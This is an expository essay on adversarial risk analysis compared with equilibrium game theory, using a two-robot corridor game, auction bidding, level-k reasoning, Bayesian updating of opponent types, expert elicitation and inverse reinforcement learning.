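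*General Social Agents* (2025) describes an experiment that economists designed to reveal a player's level. Each of two players asks for between 11 and 20 shekels and receives that amount. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other gets 20 more. A level-0 player asks for 20, a level-1 player asks for 19 to undercut level 0, a level-2 player asks for 18, and so on. A mixture of players at levels 0 to 3 and players who chose at random best fit the results across three versions of the game. An AI agent may not have the same limits as people, and researchers have begun to test language models for their level of reasoning, as in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026).

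When the opponent's payoffs are uncertain, a level-k forecast is a distribution over actions rather than a single action. In another auction example from Banks and colleagues' overview, Daphne values a book at $175 and thinks her rival, Apollo, is a level-1 bidder who treats her as non-strategic. She concludes that he will bid 90% of what the book is worth to him. Her distribution for that value is triangular, from $140 to $200 with a peak at $170, so her forecast of his bid is a triangular distribution from $126 to $180 with a peak at $153.

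If *F*(*x*) is the probability that a bid of *x* wins, Daphne should maximise her expected profit, (175 − *x*)*F*(*x*). Above the peak, *F*(*x*) = 1 − (180 − *x*)²/1458. Setting the derivative of the expected profit to zero gives a best bid of about $156.20, which wins 61% of the time and has an expected profit of about $11.50. The overview mistakenly gives the best bid as $161.67, which would win more often, 77% of the time, but has an expected profit of only about $10.26.

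### I think that it thinks

Each additional level makes the analysis harder. To work out what the counterpart expects, the analyst has to estimate the utilities and outcome probabilities the counterpart attributes to the analyst, and the forecast it thinks the analyst is using. Estimating that forecast requires the same three estimates, one level further down.

The game theorist Roger Myerson argued in 1991, in a passage quoted in Wang's *Two Applications of Adversarial Risk Analysis* (2011), that this regress defeats the whole approach. A player who imagines the opponents' situation finds that the opponents can't decide until they have predicted what the player will do. The player would therefore have to know what an intelligent person would expect the player to do, which is the original problem. Myerson concluded that the player has to abandon this approach and solve everyone's problem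 at once, as game theory does.

Adversarial risk analysis instead stops adding levels of reasoning where the analyst's information runs out. This is harmless if further levels would barely change the forecast, but in the corridor they change it a great deal. The calculation starts from the earlier forecast of 0.40, with the counterpart's collision loss *X* anywhere from 2 to 6, and uses each level's forecast as the *r* of the next.

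| Layer | Forecast that the counterpart pushes | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | Yield |
| 2 | 0.37 | Yield |
| 3 | 0.42 | Yield |
| 4 | 0.34 | Yield |
| 5 | 0.48 | Yield |
| 6 | 0.27 | Push |
| 7 | 0.69 | Yield |
| 8 | 0.11 | Push |
| 9 | 1 | Yield |
| 10 | 0 | Push |

After the tenth layer, the forecast alternates between 1 and 0 forever. Uncertainty about payoffs hides this alternation, which also appears in the simple level-k table, for a few layers but does not remove it. A robot that expects the other to push more often will push less often itself, and here each change is larger than the one before. An analyst who stops at layer 2 and one who stops at layer 5 would both yield, but neither could defend yielding by claiming that further layers would confirm it. The better defence is that the counterpart itself probably stops early, which evidence could support or refute.

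### Equilibrium seekers and mirroring opponents

The analyst could instead assume that the counterpart solves the game for an equilibrium. To forecast its choice, the analyst needs distributions for the counterpart's utilities and outcome probabilities, and for its beliefs about the analyst's. The analyst solves the game as the counterpart would see it, then chooses the best response using their own true payoffs. The analyst doesn't have to believe that anything is common knowledge, only that the counterpart reasons as though it were.

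This model doesn't give a single forecast when there are several equilibria. In the original corridor game, the counterpart pushes with probability 0, 1/3 or 1, depending on which equilibrium it plays, so the analyst also needs probabilities for the equilibria. If all three are equally likely, the forecast probability of a push is 4/9 and the analyst should yield. Computing an equilibrium can also be hard. *Auctions* notes that when bidders' values come from different distributions, no algorithm is proven to converge to the solution.

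A *mirroring* opponent analyses the analyst in the same way as the analyst analyses it. Instead of stopping the regress at some level, the analyst looks for a pair of forecasts that are consistent with each other, so that another round of reasoning would leave both unchanged. In the corridor, let *q* be the probability that the counterpart pushes. With both robots' collision losses anywhere from 2 to 6, the two conditions are

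*q* = (1/*r* − 1)/4 and *r* = (1/*q* − 1)/4,

as long as *q* and *r* are between 0.2 and 1. They hold together only when *q* and *r* are equal, which leads to 4*q*² + *q* − 1 = 0 and a forecast of about 0.39. The analyst should then yield, for an expected utility of −0.78 against −0.95 for pushing.

However, outside that range there are two more consistent pairs. If the counterpart is sure that the analyst will yield, it pushes whatever its collision loss is, and an analyst who expects this does yield. If it is sure that the analyst will push, it yields, and an analyst who expects this pushes. Forecasts of 0, 0.39 and 1 are therefore all consistent, so mirroring has the same problem in the corridor as Nash equilibrium. The layers in the table started close to 0.39 and still moved away from it.

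Wang developed mirroring for a problem in which a convoy commander chooses a route while insurgents choose where to plant bombs. He proved that at least one consistent pair of forecasts always exists, and that such a pair is a Nash equilibrium when there is no uncertainty about the payoffs. His algorithm for finding a consistent pair worked in his examples, but he did not prove that it always converges. In a small example with two routes, mirroring put the probability of an attack on the first route at 0.300, almost the same as the 0.302 in the Nash equilibrium of a game with average payoffs.

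Mirroring differs more from a Bayes–Nash equilibrium when there are three or more parties. With two bidders, it requires the same calculation as the equilibrium, though the distributions are one bidder's opinions and not common knowledge. With three, Daphne can believe that one rival will bid high and that the other expects the first to bid low. A common prior rules out that combination, but such beliefs are ordinary when one bidder knows something that another doesn't.

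### Opponents who do not maximise expected utility

All the strategic models above assume that the counterpart maximises expected utility. *Modeling Adversaries in Counterterrorism Decisions Using Prospect Theory* (2016) objects that experiments show people do not choose this way. Prospect theory describes their actual choices, including their tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains. The analyst can still simulate the opponent's choice many times and count the results, but uses prospect theory instead of expected utility to determine the opponent's best option in each draw.

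Suppose the payoffs in the corridor table are sums of money, and the counterpart counts every loss double. Yielding is then worth −4*r* to it and pushing is worth (1 − *r*) − 8*r*, so it pushes only when *r* is below 1/5 instead of 1/3. The analyst has to estimate how much extra weight the counterpart gives to losses. Psychologists have measured this in people, but an agent's training may or may not have produced anything similar.

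An opponent might also guard against the worst case. In the corridor, the worst result of yielding is −2 and the worst result of pushing is −4, so this opponent always yields. The same rule doesn't help predict bids in an auction. A bidder can always be outbid and end up with nothing, so every bid up to the item's value has the same worst case.

### Mixing the models and learning from behaviour

An analyst who doesn't know which of these models is right can again average their forecasts, weighted by probability. Suppose the analyst assigns a probability of 0.3 to level 0, 0.5 to level 1 and 0.2 to level 2. The chance of a push is then 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.35. An *opponent type* is a fully specified hypothesis about how the counterpart chooses.

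The analyst should then yield, because yielding has an expected utility of −0.70 and pushing −0.75. The most likely type is level 1, which yields, so an analyst who responded only to that type would push. That choice ignores how much the analyst could lose if the opponent is another type.

*Orchestrating Level-K Policies Against Unknown Opponents in Partially-Observable Dynamic Games* (Kalanther, Bharvirkar and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem in simulated chases. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train pursuers' responses to evaders at several levels, then compared ways of choosing among those responses during a chase. One program estimated the evader's level and used the matching response. Another learned to choose the response that led to the highest return, without identifying the level. The second program did better, even after the researchers trained the first on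 chases that it had directed itself. The second often chose a response that did not match the evader's true level. However, the evaders always came from this known set of levels and never changed level during a chase, so the experiment did not test an unfamiliar opponent.

Ejaz and colleagues suggest a different shortcut, finding the best bid under each model and averaging the bids. The average can be a bad bid. Suppose a bidder values an item at $175 and thinks the rival is equally likely to bid just under $100 or just under $160. The best responses are $100 and $160, which average $130. But a bid of $130 wins in the same cases as a bid of $100 and costs $30 more. The analyst should average the forecasts first and then choose the best action, as *Auctions* recommends.

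After each meeting, the analyst can use Bayes' rule to update the probability of each counterpart type. The analyst multiplies each type's current probability by the probability that a counterpart of that type would act as this one did, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

| | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Chance of a push next time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any meeting | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
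| After one push | 0.43 | 0 | 0.57 | 0.79 |
| After one yield | 0.23 | 0.77 | 0 | 0.12 |

Rios Insua and colleagues interpret the updated probabilities as a measure of how valid each model is. This measure is only relative, because the probabilities always add up to 1. If every model on the list is wrong, the least bad one can still end up with nearly all of the probability.

The zeros in the table are dangerous because levels 1 and 2 never err in this model, so a single contrary action rules them out for good. Suppose the counterpart is a level-1 robot, but a faulty sensor makes it push at the first meeting. The probability of level 1 drops to zero. When the robot yields at the second meeting, the probability of level 2 also drops to zero, which leaves only level 0 and a forecast of 0.5 forever. Even if the robot then yields a hundred times in a row, the analyst will keep yielding too, getting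 0 each time instead of 1.

To avoid this, the analyst can give every type some chance of error. *CHBench* (2025), a benchmark for strategic reasoning in language models, assigns an error rate to each level above 0. With an error rate of 5% in the corridor, a level-1 robot pushes 5% of the time and a level-2 robot 95%. The forecast probability of a push starts at 0.37 and rises to 0.70 after the faulty push. It then falls to 0.44, 0.34 and 0.26 over the next three yields. The analyst can then start pushing, having lost a few meetings to the fault instead of all of them.

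### Testing the approach on a road network

In their study of graph traversal, Banks and colleagues also measure how much it helps to model the opponent. A traveller moves through a 6-by-6 grid of junctions and may face either a Type 0 opponent, who reduces the payoff at the best neighbouring junction, or a Type 1 opponent, who usually reduces it at the second best.

The traveller learns much more cautiously than the analyst in the corridor. The first observation, however clear, can raise the expected probability of Type 0 from 1/2 to at most 2/3. The updating rule allows for the possibility that the opponent might choose his type again at each move, so no single observation can rule out a type. This protects the traveller from the faulty sensor problem, but it wastes information if, as in the simulations, the opponent never changes type.

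The experiment had a factorial design, which means that the researchers ran every combination of several factors:

- no opponent, a Type 0 opponent or a Type 1 opponent;
- a traveller who allowed for an opponent or one who did not;
- expectations about payoffs that were accurate, 10% too low or 10% too high;
- one of three methods for searching ahead.

This makes 54 combinations. The researchers ran each on the same 100 randomly generated networks, for 5,400 runs in total.

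The average reward was about 70 without an opponent and between 30 and 40 with one. A traveller who allowed for an opponent earned roughly five points more than one who didn't if an opponent was present, and nearly five fewer if not. Because these differences are similar in size, a traveller who is unsure should allow for an opponent if the chance of there being one is more than about a half. Getting payoffs wrong by 10% made almost no difference when there was an opponent.

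The benefit varied between networks. In one network shown in detail, a traveller who looked only one step ahead earned 56.56 without an opponent. With a Type 0 opponent, the traveller earned 29.63 when ignoring the opponent and 41.24 when accounting for him.

On average, though, a traveller with a good model of the opponent recovered only a small part of the reward that the opponent took away. The opponent's presence and type account for about two-thirds of the variation in rewards across the runs, while the match between the traveller's assumption and the actual opponent accounts for less than 1%. The test was also favourable, because every opponent was one of the two types the traveller considered. The experiment does not measure how much a traveller would lose by considering only these two types and meeting a third.

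## How the method compares with equilibrium analysis

Adversarial risk analysis and equilibrium analysis can recommend different actions even when they start from the same uncertainty about a counterpart. They always agree in the simple case where the analyst has no private information and moves once, in full view of the counterpart.

### When the counterpart sees the move

In a Bayesian game of this kind, the counterpart's type τ fixes its utilities and probabilities, and the analyst has a prior *P*(τ) over the types. Let *b*(*d*, τ) be the best reply of type τ to the analyst's action *d*, and let *u*(*d*, *a*) be the analyst's utility from a pair of actions, averaged over any uncertain outcomes. The Bayes–Nash solution is the *d* that maximises

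Σ *P*(τ) *u*(*d*, *b*(*d*, τ)),

summed over the types. Banks and colleagues show in three steps that this is the same quantity that adversarial risk analysis maximises:

1. Sort the types into groups according to their best reply to *d*. All the types in a group give the analyst the same utility, *u*(*d*, *a*).
2. Add up the prior probabilities within each group. The total for the group that replies with *a* is the probability that *a* is the counterpart's best reply, which is the forecast π(*a* | *d*).
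3. Replace the sum over types with a sum over groups, which gives Σ *u*(*d*, *a*) π(*a* | *d*).

In the corridor, the robot that enters the lane first has an expected utility of −0.67 from pushing, averaged over the counterpart's types. This matches the earlier calculation, which used a one-third probability that the counterpart would push.

The two methods agree because the counterpart doesn't have to guess what the analyst will do. Only the analyst's prior enters the calculation, so it makes no difference whether the counterpart knows or shares it. Banks and colleagues consider adversarial risk analysis useful in practice for such games because it gives the analyst a way to specify the types and the prior, which Bayesian game theory takes as given.

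### When both sides choose at once

If the robots choose simultaneously, a type's best reply depends on *r*, the probability it assigns to the analyst pushing. In a Bayes–Nash equilibrium, *r* has to match how often the analyst's own types push. In adversarial risk analysis, *r* can be whatever the analyst thinks the counterpart believes, even if that belief is wrong.

Suppose it is common knowledge that each robot's collision loss is between 2 and 6. In the Bayes–Nash equilibria, the counterpart then pushes with probability 0, 0.39 or 1, the same three values as for a mirroring opponent. An analyst who believes that *r* is between 0.5 and 1 instead forecasts a 0.10 probability of a push. This forecast matches no equilibrium, but it is reasonable if the counterpart expects a bold analyst.

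Adversarial risk analysis gives a single recommendation even when there are several equilibria, because the analyst's choice of a distribution for *r* takes the place of selecting an equilibrium. An analyst with no evidence about *r* is therefore hardly better off than one who has three equilibria and no way to choose among them, although the first has at least stated the assumption the advice depends on.

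*Computational adversarial risk analysis for general security games* assumes that the attacker treats the defender as non-strategic and that the defender reasons one level above him. This makes the calculation manageable, but an attacker who learned of the defender's plan might no longer choose what the defender forecast.

The two methods differ more when a third party is involved. Suppose three robots meet at a junction where only one can pass at a time. A robot that pushes alone gets 1, one that pushes into another gets −4, and one that yields gets −2 if anyone pushes and 0 if nobody does. The analyst has learned that the third robot's owner reprogrammed it to yield to everyone, but the second robot still expects it to push. The second robot should therefore yield, so the analyst's robot can safely push. If all three knew about the reprogramming, the analyst's robot and the second robot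 would face the original game, which has three equilibria.

A Bayesian game can include this case by treating the news about the third robot as the analyst's private information. The analyst and the second robot would then need a common prior on how likely the reprogramming was and how likely the analyst was to hear of it. Under a common prior, players' beliefs can differ only if they have different information, but the programmers at two firms may well have the same information and still disagree.

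### Ruling out dominated actions

One action *dominates* another if it does at least as well whatever the opponent does, and better in at least one case. Game theorists consider never recommending a dominated action a basic requirement for a method. Banks and colleagues report that adversarial risk analysis meets this requirement if the forecast gives each of the opponent's actions a positive probability.

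Suppose the method recommends *d* but *d*′ dominates it. Then *d*′ has at least as much utility as *d* against every action of the opponent, and more against at least one. Because that action has nonzero probability, *d*′ has higher expected utility, so the method could not have recommended *d*.

A third option for the analyst's robot, hesitating and then yielding, shows why the probabilities must be positive. Hesitating gives −2 if the counterpart pushes, the same as yielding at once, but −1 instead of 0 if the counterpart yields. Yielding at once therefore weakly dominates hesitating. If the forecast assigns probability 1 to the counterpart pushing, both options have an expected utility of −2, and a program might pick either. If the forecast assigns any positive probability to the counterpart yielding, the program will not choose to hesitate.

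The analyst can also rule out actions for the counterpart. An action gets a probability of zero if, whatever the analyst does, the highest utility it could give the counterpart is below the lowest utility that another action could give. For example, if the analyst is sure that the counterpart's collision loss *X* is below 2, the counterpart does better by pushing in every case, so the analyst can rule out yielding. The analyst can then re-examine their own options and repeat the process until no more actions can be removed. Because each removed action has a probability of zero in the forecast, the guarantee then covers only the counterpart's remaining actions.

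Avoiding dominated actions is a weak guarantee. In the original corridor game, neither yielding nor pushing is dominated, so this guarantee does not protect an analyst whose forecast is badly wrong.

### The dispute in Management Science

The 1982 exchange in *Management Science* was about whether a player may simply choose a probability for the opponent's action. Kadane and Larkey held that a player needs only such a probability, and should then maximise expected utility. *Prediction, Bayesian Deliberation and Correlated Equilibrium* summarises their reasoning. No principle of Bayesian rationality specifies how a player should form beliefs about the others. Whether the others are rational, and whether they think the player is, are empirical questions, and the player should use all the available evidence on how they behave. Players who follow this advice may all be rational and still not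 reach a Nash equilibrium.

Kadane and Larkey concluded that on this view some of game theory's main distinctions seem unimportant, such as the one between two-player and many-player games. The distinction between playing once and playing repeatedly becomes more important. They wanted economists to study where players' beliefs come from, and suggested cognitive psychology as a source of predictive theories.

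Harsanyi replied that game theory's solution concepts describe what it means to act rationally when all players expect each other to do so. He wrote that rejecting them was "throwing away an important piece of information". He added that game theory can help players form reasonable expectations even when they do not expect complete rationality from each other.

The earlier example, in which 40% of units of the counterpart's model have heavy bumpers, shows when this information is valuable. If an ordinary counterpart works out that a rational analyst will yield, it should push and get a payoff of 1. If it ignored the analyst's reasoning and assumed the analyst was equally likely to push or yield, it would yield and get 0.

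In the original game, the same information doesn't help, because it is consistent with either robot pushing or yielding. Harsanyi is right that knowledge of the other side's rationality is evidence a forecast should use, but it isn't always enough to pick out an equilibrium. Kadane and Larkey are right that a rational player may act on a belief that belongs to no equilibrium, but this doesn't make the belief a good one.

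The two sides briefly replied to each other once more in the same issue, and others joined the debate the following year. *Note—On Choosing Between Rev. Bayes and Prof. Von Neumann* (1983) called the two approaches "virtually first cousins" but argued that managers should pay attention to the differences. Roth's *Note—Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games* (1983) added empirical results. Rothkopf, in *Note—Modeling Semirational Competitive Behavior* (1983), focused on bidding and described two models in which competitors act partly on a rational analysis of the situation and partly on other factors.

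In *The Confusion of Is and Ought in Game Theoretic Contexts* (1983), Kadane and Larkey argued that researchers often confuse claims about how people should decide with claims about how they do, and that this confusion persists partly because models are poorly tested. Equilibria make this confusion easy because they are used both to advise each player and to predict what the others will do.

Adversarial risk analysis separates advice from prediction. The advice is for the analyst to maximise expected utility, while the model of the counterpart is a prediction that evidence can show to be wrong. The method also uses Harsanyi's idea of types, and one type the analyst can consider is a counterpart who looks for an equilibrium.

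### Guarantees that need no forecast

In some games, an equilibrium strategy protects a player who knows nothing about the opponent. In *matching pennies*, the analyst and an opponent each show heads or tails on a coin. The analyst wins 1 if the coins match and loses 1 if they don't. The only equilibrium is for both players to choose at random with equal chances. An analyst who does this wins half the time whatever the opponent does, so the analyst's average payoff is zero.

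If the analyst forecasts that the opponent will show heads 60% of the time, the best response is to show heads every time, which has an expected utility of 0.2 per round. But an opponent who works this out can show tails every time, and the analyst then gets −1 per round.

Always showing heads has an expected utility of 0.2(1 − *w*) − *w*, where *w* is the probability the analyst assigns to facing an opponent who can anticipate this choice. When *w* is more than 1/6, this is below zero and the analyst does better to toss a coin, provided the opponent can't predict the toss. An analyst can therefore reach the equilibrium strategy through a forecast, but only by considering that the opponent may also be forecasting.

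Matching pennies is a *zero-sum* game, meaning one player's gain is always the other's loss. In such games, an equilibrium strategy also gives the best available guarantee. The corridor game is not zero-sum, and its mixed equilibrium strategy does not give the best guarantee. Yielding guarantees the analyst at least −2, and no other strategy guarantees as much. The mixed equilibrium strategy, pushing one time in three, gives an average of −2.67 against a robot that always pushes.

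In the corridor, an analyst who always yields is guaranteed to avoid a collision, but also gives up the chance to get through first, even when the counterpart is very likely to make way. Banks and colleagues make a similar complaint about game theory in general, saying that it leads defenders to spend resources on protection against opponents more ruthless than the ones they usually face. The complaint applies more to worst-case reasoning than to equilibrium analysis, since a robot pushes in two of the corridor's three equilibria.

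Equilibrium analysis also needs fewer inputs. Banks and colleagues count four: each side's utilities and outcome probabilities. A forecast with adversarial risk analysis needs five if the analyst directly estimates what the opponent expects the analyst to do, and seven if the analyst derives it from another layer of reasoning. Needing fewer inputs is an advantage only when the analyst knows all four, because equilibrium analysis treats them as common knowledge.

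### Errors about the opponent

Ekin and colleagues used their security-protocol game to test how much an equilibrium solution depends on knowing the opponent exactly. The solution is level 8 when the hacker's appetite for risk is fixed at the best estimate.

They then generated 10,000 variations of the hacker. In each, they drew the hacker's appetite for risk from a uniform distribution between 0 and 2, made small random changes to the hacker's estimates of success, and solved the game again. Level 8 was the best defence in only 25% of the variations, while level 9 was best in 42% and level 7 in 16%. In the worst case, the organisation lost 42.5% of its expected utility by sticking with level 8.

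Adversarial risk analysis recommended level 9. The recommendation stayed the same when Ekin and colleagues tested it by making the organisation much less certain about the hacker's estimates of success, with variances more than 50 times larger.

The two tests differ. The first measured how the equilibrium solution performed against thousands of specific hackers, while the second changed one assumption in the forecast and checked whether the advice changed. Level 9 was itself the best choice for fewer than half of the hackers in the first test.

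However, the paper's payoffs suggest that level 9 is the safer choice. With the hacker's estimates of success at their average values, an organisation that always chose level 9 would lose at most about 8% on the same measure, because it could err only by buying more protection than it needs. An organisation at level 8 may face an attack that level 9 would have deterred.

Banks and colleagues cite this work to support the claim that the method's solutions tend to be more robust than Nash equilibria. They attribute this to the equilibrium calculation using single estimates, while the forecast uses a whole distribution. But the game is sequential, so a Bayes–Nash analysis with the same distribution over hackers would also recommend level 9. The experiment is evidence for accounting for uncertainty about the opponent, but it does not show that one-sided forecasts are better than equilibria that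 also account for that uncertainty.

It also leaves out *r*, the input that caused the most trouble in the corridor, because a hacker who sees the defence doesn't need a belief about it.

Ekin and colleagues still recommend equilibrium analysis when the analyst has complete information. The analyst should solve the game in the usual way, test the solution as above, and use it if it is stable. If it is unstable, or if information is missing, the analyst should turn to adversarial risk analysis and test that solution too. If that solution is unstable, the analyst should collect more data and, as a last resort, choose the action with the smallest possible regret.

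### When both robots use the method

Adversarial risk analysis advises one party, but the other party can use it too. Suppose both robots in the corridor lose 4 in a collision, and each believes the other's loss is between 2 and 6. Each also thinks the other expects boldness, and puts the other's *r* between 0.5 and 1. Each then forecasts that the other will push with probability 0.10, and decides to push, for an expected utility of 0.52. They collide, and each gets −4.

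Both robots calculated correctly from what they believed, but each was wrong about the other's beliefs. Each thought the other put the chance of meeting a bold robot at one half or more, when the other actually put it at 0.10. If each had allowed *r* to be anywhere from 0 to 1, both would have forecast 0.40, yielded and got 0. That is better than the −2/3 they would average in the mixed equilibrium, but both forecasts would still have been wrong.

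In an equilibrium, by contrast, each player's choice is a best response to what the other actually does. An adviser could therefore announce an equilibrium to both owners without giving either a reason to depart from it, whereas announcing the two one-sided recommendations to push would give both a reason to change their minds. This advantage depends on both sides choosing the same equilibrium, because two robots that each pick the equilibrium they prefer will also collide.

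Learning from experience may not solve the problem. Suppose each robot forecasts the other from past meetings, using the counting formula for non-strategic opponents with both starting counts at 1, and yields when the two options are equally good. At the first meeting, each robot forecasts a 1/2 probability that the other will push, so both yield. At the second, the forecast is 1/3, which makes the two options equally good, so both yield again. At the third, the forecast is 1/4, so both push and collide.

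The collision raises the forecast to 0.4, and the cycle starts again. The robots collide at every third meeting and average −4/3 each, which is twice as bad as in the mixed equilibrium. Each robot's long-run forecast is still accurate, since the other pushes one time in three. But because the robots have the same history and follow the same rule, they always push at the same time, which the forecast doesn't capture.

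### What is lost when cooperation is possible

The word "adversarial" may lead the analyst to choose the wrong model of the counterpart. In the website case from Ekin and colleagues, the attacker is a competitor that gains exactly the market share the firm loses, so it makes sense to assume that the attacker benefits from the harm. In the corridor, however, a collision is the worst outcome for both robots. If the analyst took the counterpart's payoffs to be the reverse of the analyst's own, the counterpart in the analyst's model would gain 4 from a collision. It would then push whatever the analyst did, so the analyst would always yield.

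Even with the right payoffs, the method finds the best action for one party and has no step for finding an arrangement both would prefer. For example, the robots could agree to toss a coin that both can see, with the winner going first. Each would average −0.5, better than in the mixed equilibrium, and neither would have reason to break the agreement after the toss. The loser gets −2 by yielding to a robot that is about to push, but −4 by colliding with it.

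The robots' forecasts determine whether they would accept the coin toss. Two robots that allow *r* to be anywhere from 0 to 1 each expect −0.80 without an agreement, so both would accept. The two overconfident robots each expect 0.52 from pushing, so both would refuse and then collide. The analyst can add "propose a coin toss" to the list of actions and forecast the reply, but has to think of that action first.

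Repeated meetings offer another way to cooperate. Suppose both robots have been yielding and receiving 0 each, but the counterpart will push at every later meeting if the analyst ever pushes. An analyst who considers one meeting at a time will push, because they forecast that the counterpart will yield, and will gain 1. From then on, the analyst can do no better than yield and lose 2 per meeting. If the chance of another meeting is more than 1/3 after every meeting, the expected loss exceeds the gain.

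The method can represent this if the forecast depends on the earlier actions of both the analyst and the counterpart. The analyst then has to choose a plan for the whole series of meetings, and needs to forecast how the counterpart would respond to each possible plan.

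## Where the probabilities come from

The corridor forecasts started from assumed ranges, such as a collision loss between 2 and 6. In practice, experts can estimate these ranges, and the analyst can correct them using the counterpart's past behaviour. If the counterpart is an AI agent, the analyst may also be able to test it, which nobody can do with a terrorist or a rival bidder.

### Asking experts about the parts

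An expert can directly state how likely an opponent is to act. The alternative is *decomposition*, in which the expert answers simpler questions about the opponent's aims, means and beliefs, and the analyst computes the probability from the answers. Ríos Insua, Banks and colleagues, in *Adversarial Risk Analysis as a Decomposition Method for Structured Expert Judgement Modelling*, apply this to an attacker who sees a defence and then decides whether to attack. They give a failed attack a utility of 0 and a successful one a utility of 1. The expert then estimates two quantities:

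- the attacker's utility from doing nothing, which equals the chance of success at which he would be indifferent between attacking and not attacking;
- the chance of success as the attacker sees it, with the defence and without it.

The attacker attacks if their perceived chance of success is higher than their utility of doing nothing. The expert is unsure of both, so they give a distribution for each. In one example, the utility of doing nothing averages 1/3, and the perceived chance of success is between 0.5 and 1 without the defence and between 0.1 and 0.4 with it. These distributions give a forecast probability of attack of 0.92 without the defence and 0.43 with it.

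Experts who find it difficult to give probability distributions need only rank targets by how attractive they are to the adversary, as in *Expert Elicitation of Adversary Preferences Using Ordinal Judgments*. The analyst then uses the rankings to derive distributions for the weight the adversary gives to each feature of a target, and includes disagreement between experts as part of the uncertainty.

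Ríos Insua and colleagues used a simulation to argue that decomposition gives more precise forecasts, but the two variances they compared measure different things. The variance for direct forecasts, about 0.056, describes how widely an uninformed expert's answers could range, while the variance for decomposed forecasts, about 0.00002, is just the sampling error from estimating one fixed probability with 10,000 random draws. A million draws would make that variance 100 times smaller, although the expert would know nothing more about the attacker.

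Gomez, Rios and colleagues (2025) ran a better test, with people and real events, in *Forecasting Adversarial Actions Using Judgment Decomposition-Recomposition*. In April 2019, 96 participants forecast three decisions over the next 30 days, including whether the British prime minister, Theresa May, would call an election. Each participant first estimated the probability of each decision directly. They then estimated the lowest chance of success at which the decision maker would act, and the actual chance of success.

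The researchers combined these two estimates in several ways and compared the results with the direct forecasts. They scored both with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 0.5 always scores 0.25.

Treating the estimates as exact gave worse scores than direct judgement. This method assumed that the decision maker was certain to act whenever success looked likely enough. Adding uncertainty around the estimates, as adversarial risk analysis does, gave better scores. So did two formulas from research on consumer choice, in which a more attractive option is more likely but not certain to be chosen. Even so, about half of the scores were worse than 0.25.

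Part of the improvement probably came from caution. The combined forecasts helped the weakest participants and hurt the best ones. One of the consumer-choice formulas can't give a probability below 0.27 or above 0.73, so it limits the penalty for a mistake regardless of what the participant knows. The 288 forecasts covered only three events, which is a small basis for a general conclusion about accuracy.

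Simply imagining the opponent's position seems to help very little. In *Role Thinking*, researchers asked people to put themselves in the place of the parties to nine conflicts and predict their decisions. Naval postgraduate students were right 31% of the time and less experienced students 33%, compared with 28% for guessing. When groups of novices acted out the conflicts with each other, their decisions matched the real ones 60% of the time.

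*There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition* quotes a warning that decomposition can reduce accuracy if the parts are less familiar than the whole. This is a serious concern with an AI counterpart, because an engineer who has watched many delivery robots may know roughly how often they push but have no idea what a particular model predicts other robots will do.

### Counting past choices

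With a record of the counterpart's choices, the analyst can use the counting formula for non-strategic opponents, which gives each action a starting count and adds one whenever the opponent takes that action. The counts are the parameters of a *Dirichlet distribution*, a probability distribution over sets of probabilities that add up to 1, and the forecast is its mean.

The proportions of the starting counts can express an expert's forecast, and their total is the number of observed meetings the forecast counts as. Suppose an expert forecasts a 0.40 probability of a push, and the counterpart then pushes in two of ten meetings.

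| Weight of the expert's forecast | Starting counts (push, yield) | Updated forecast | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 meetings | 4, 6 | 6/20 = 0.30 | Push |
| 40 meetings | 16, 24 | 18/50 = 0.36 | Yield |

The advice depends on how much the analyst trusts the expert. Even with the lower weight, there is a 35% probability that the counterpart's long-run rate of pushing is above one third, so a few more meetings could reverse the advice.

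The analyst can also keep separate counts for different situations. Suppose the counterpart pushed five of the six times the analyst had yielded in the previous meeting, but only one of the six times the analyst had pushed. With starting counts of 1, the combined record gives a forecast of 0.50. The separate records give 0.75 after the analyst yields and 0.25 after the analyst pushes. The combined forecast leaves out how the counterpart responds to the analyst, but each separate forecast is based on only half as much data.

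Records of past behavior can be more useful for forecasting an AI agent than a person. Robots that run the same trained model follow the same policy, so the analyst can pool their records, whereas two human drivers at the same company may behave quite differently. But a software update can make all of the robots' records obsolete at once.

### Working back from behaviour to aims

A count of how often the counterpart pushed does not show why it pushed, so it is a poor guide to a corridor with different stakes. *Inverse reinforcement learning* tries to infer from an agent's behaviour its *reward function*, the numbers it acts to maximise. If this works, the analyst can predict what the agent will do in new situations.

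Many different aims can explain the same behaviour. In the corridor, a robot may push because it would lose little in a collision or because it expects the analyst to yield. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that infinitely many reward functions may fit an agent's behaviour in a single environment. A reward function that gives every action the same value fits any behaviour.

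Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, work out exactly which reward functions fit. They assume that the agent makes random choices but takes better actions more often. Let π(*a* | *s*) be the probability that it takes action *a* in state *s*, and let *T*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) be the probability that this leads to state *s*′. The discount factor γ is the weight of a reward one step later compared with one now, and λ sets the amount of randomness. The reward functions that fit are

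*f*(*s*, *a*) = λ log π(*a* | *s*) − γ Σ *T*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) *v*(*s*′) + *v*(*s*),

where *v*(*s*) is the value of being in state *s*, and can be any number. There is therefore one free number for each state, even if the observer knows the agent's policy perfectly. Behaviour alone does not separate the reward for an action from the value of where it leads.

For example, suppose a robot at the near end of a corridor pushes 80% of the time, with λ = 1 and γ = 0.9. Pushing takes it to the far end, while yielding leaves it at the near end, which has a value of 0. If the far end is also worth 0, the formula gives rewards of −0.22 for pushing and −1.61 for yielding, so the robot prefers pushing for its own sake. If the far end is worth 10, the reward for pushing is −9.22, so the robot dislikes pushing but does it to reach the far end, and this explanation fits the 80% as exactly as the first.

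If someone blocked the corridor, pushing would also leave the robot at the near end. A robot that likes pushing would still push 80% of the time, while one that wants to reach the far end would push about once in 2,000 times. Observing the robot in this environment would show which explanation is right.

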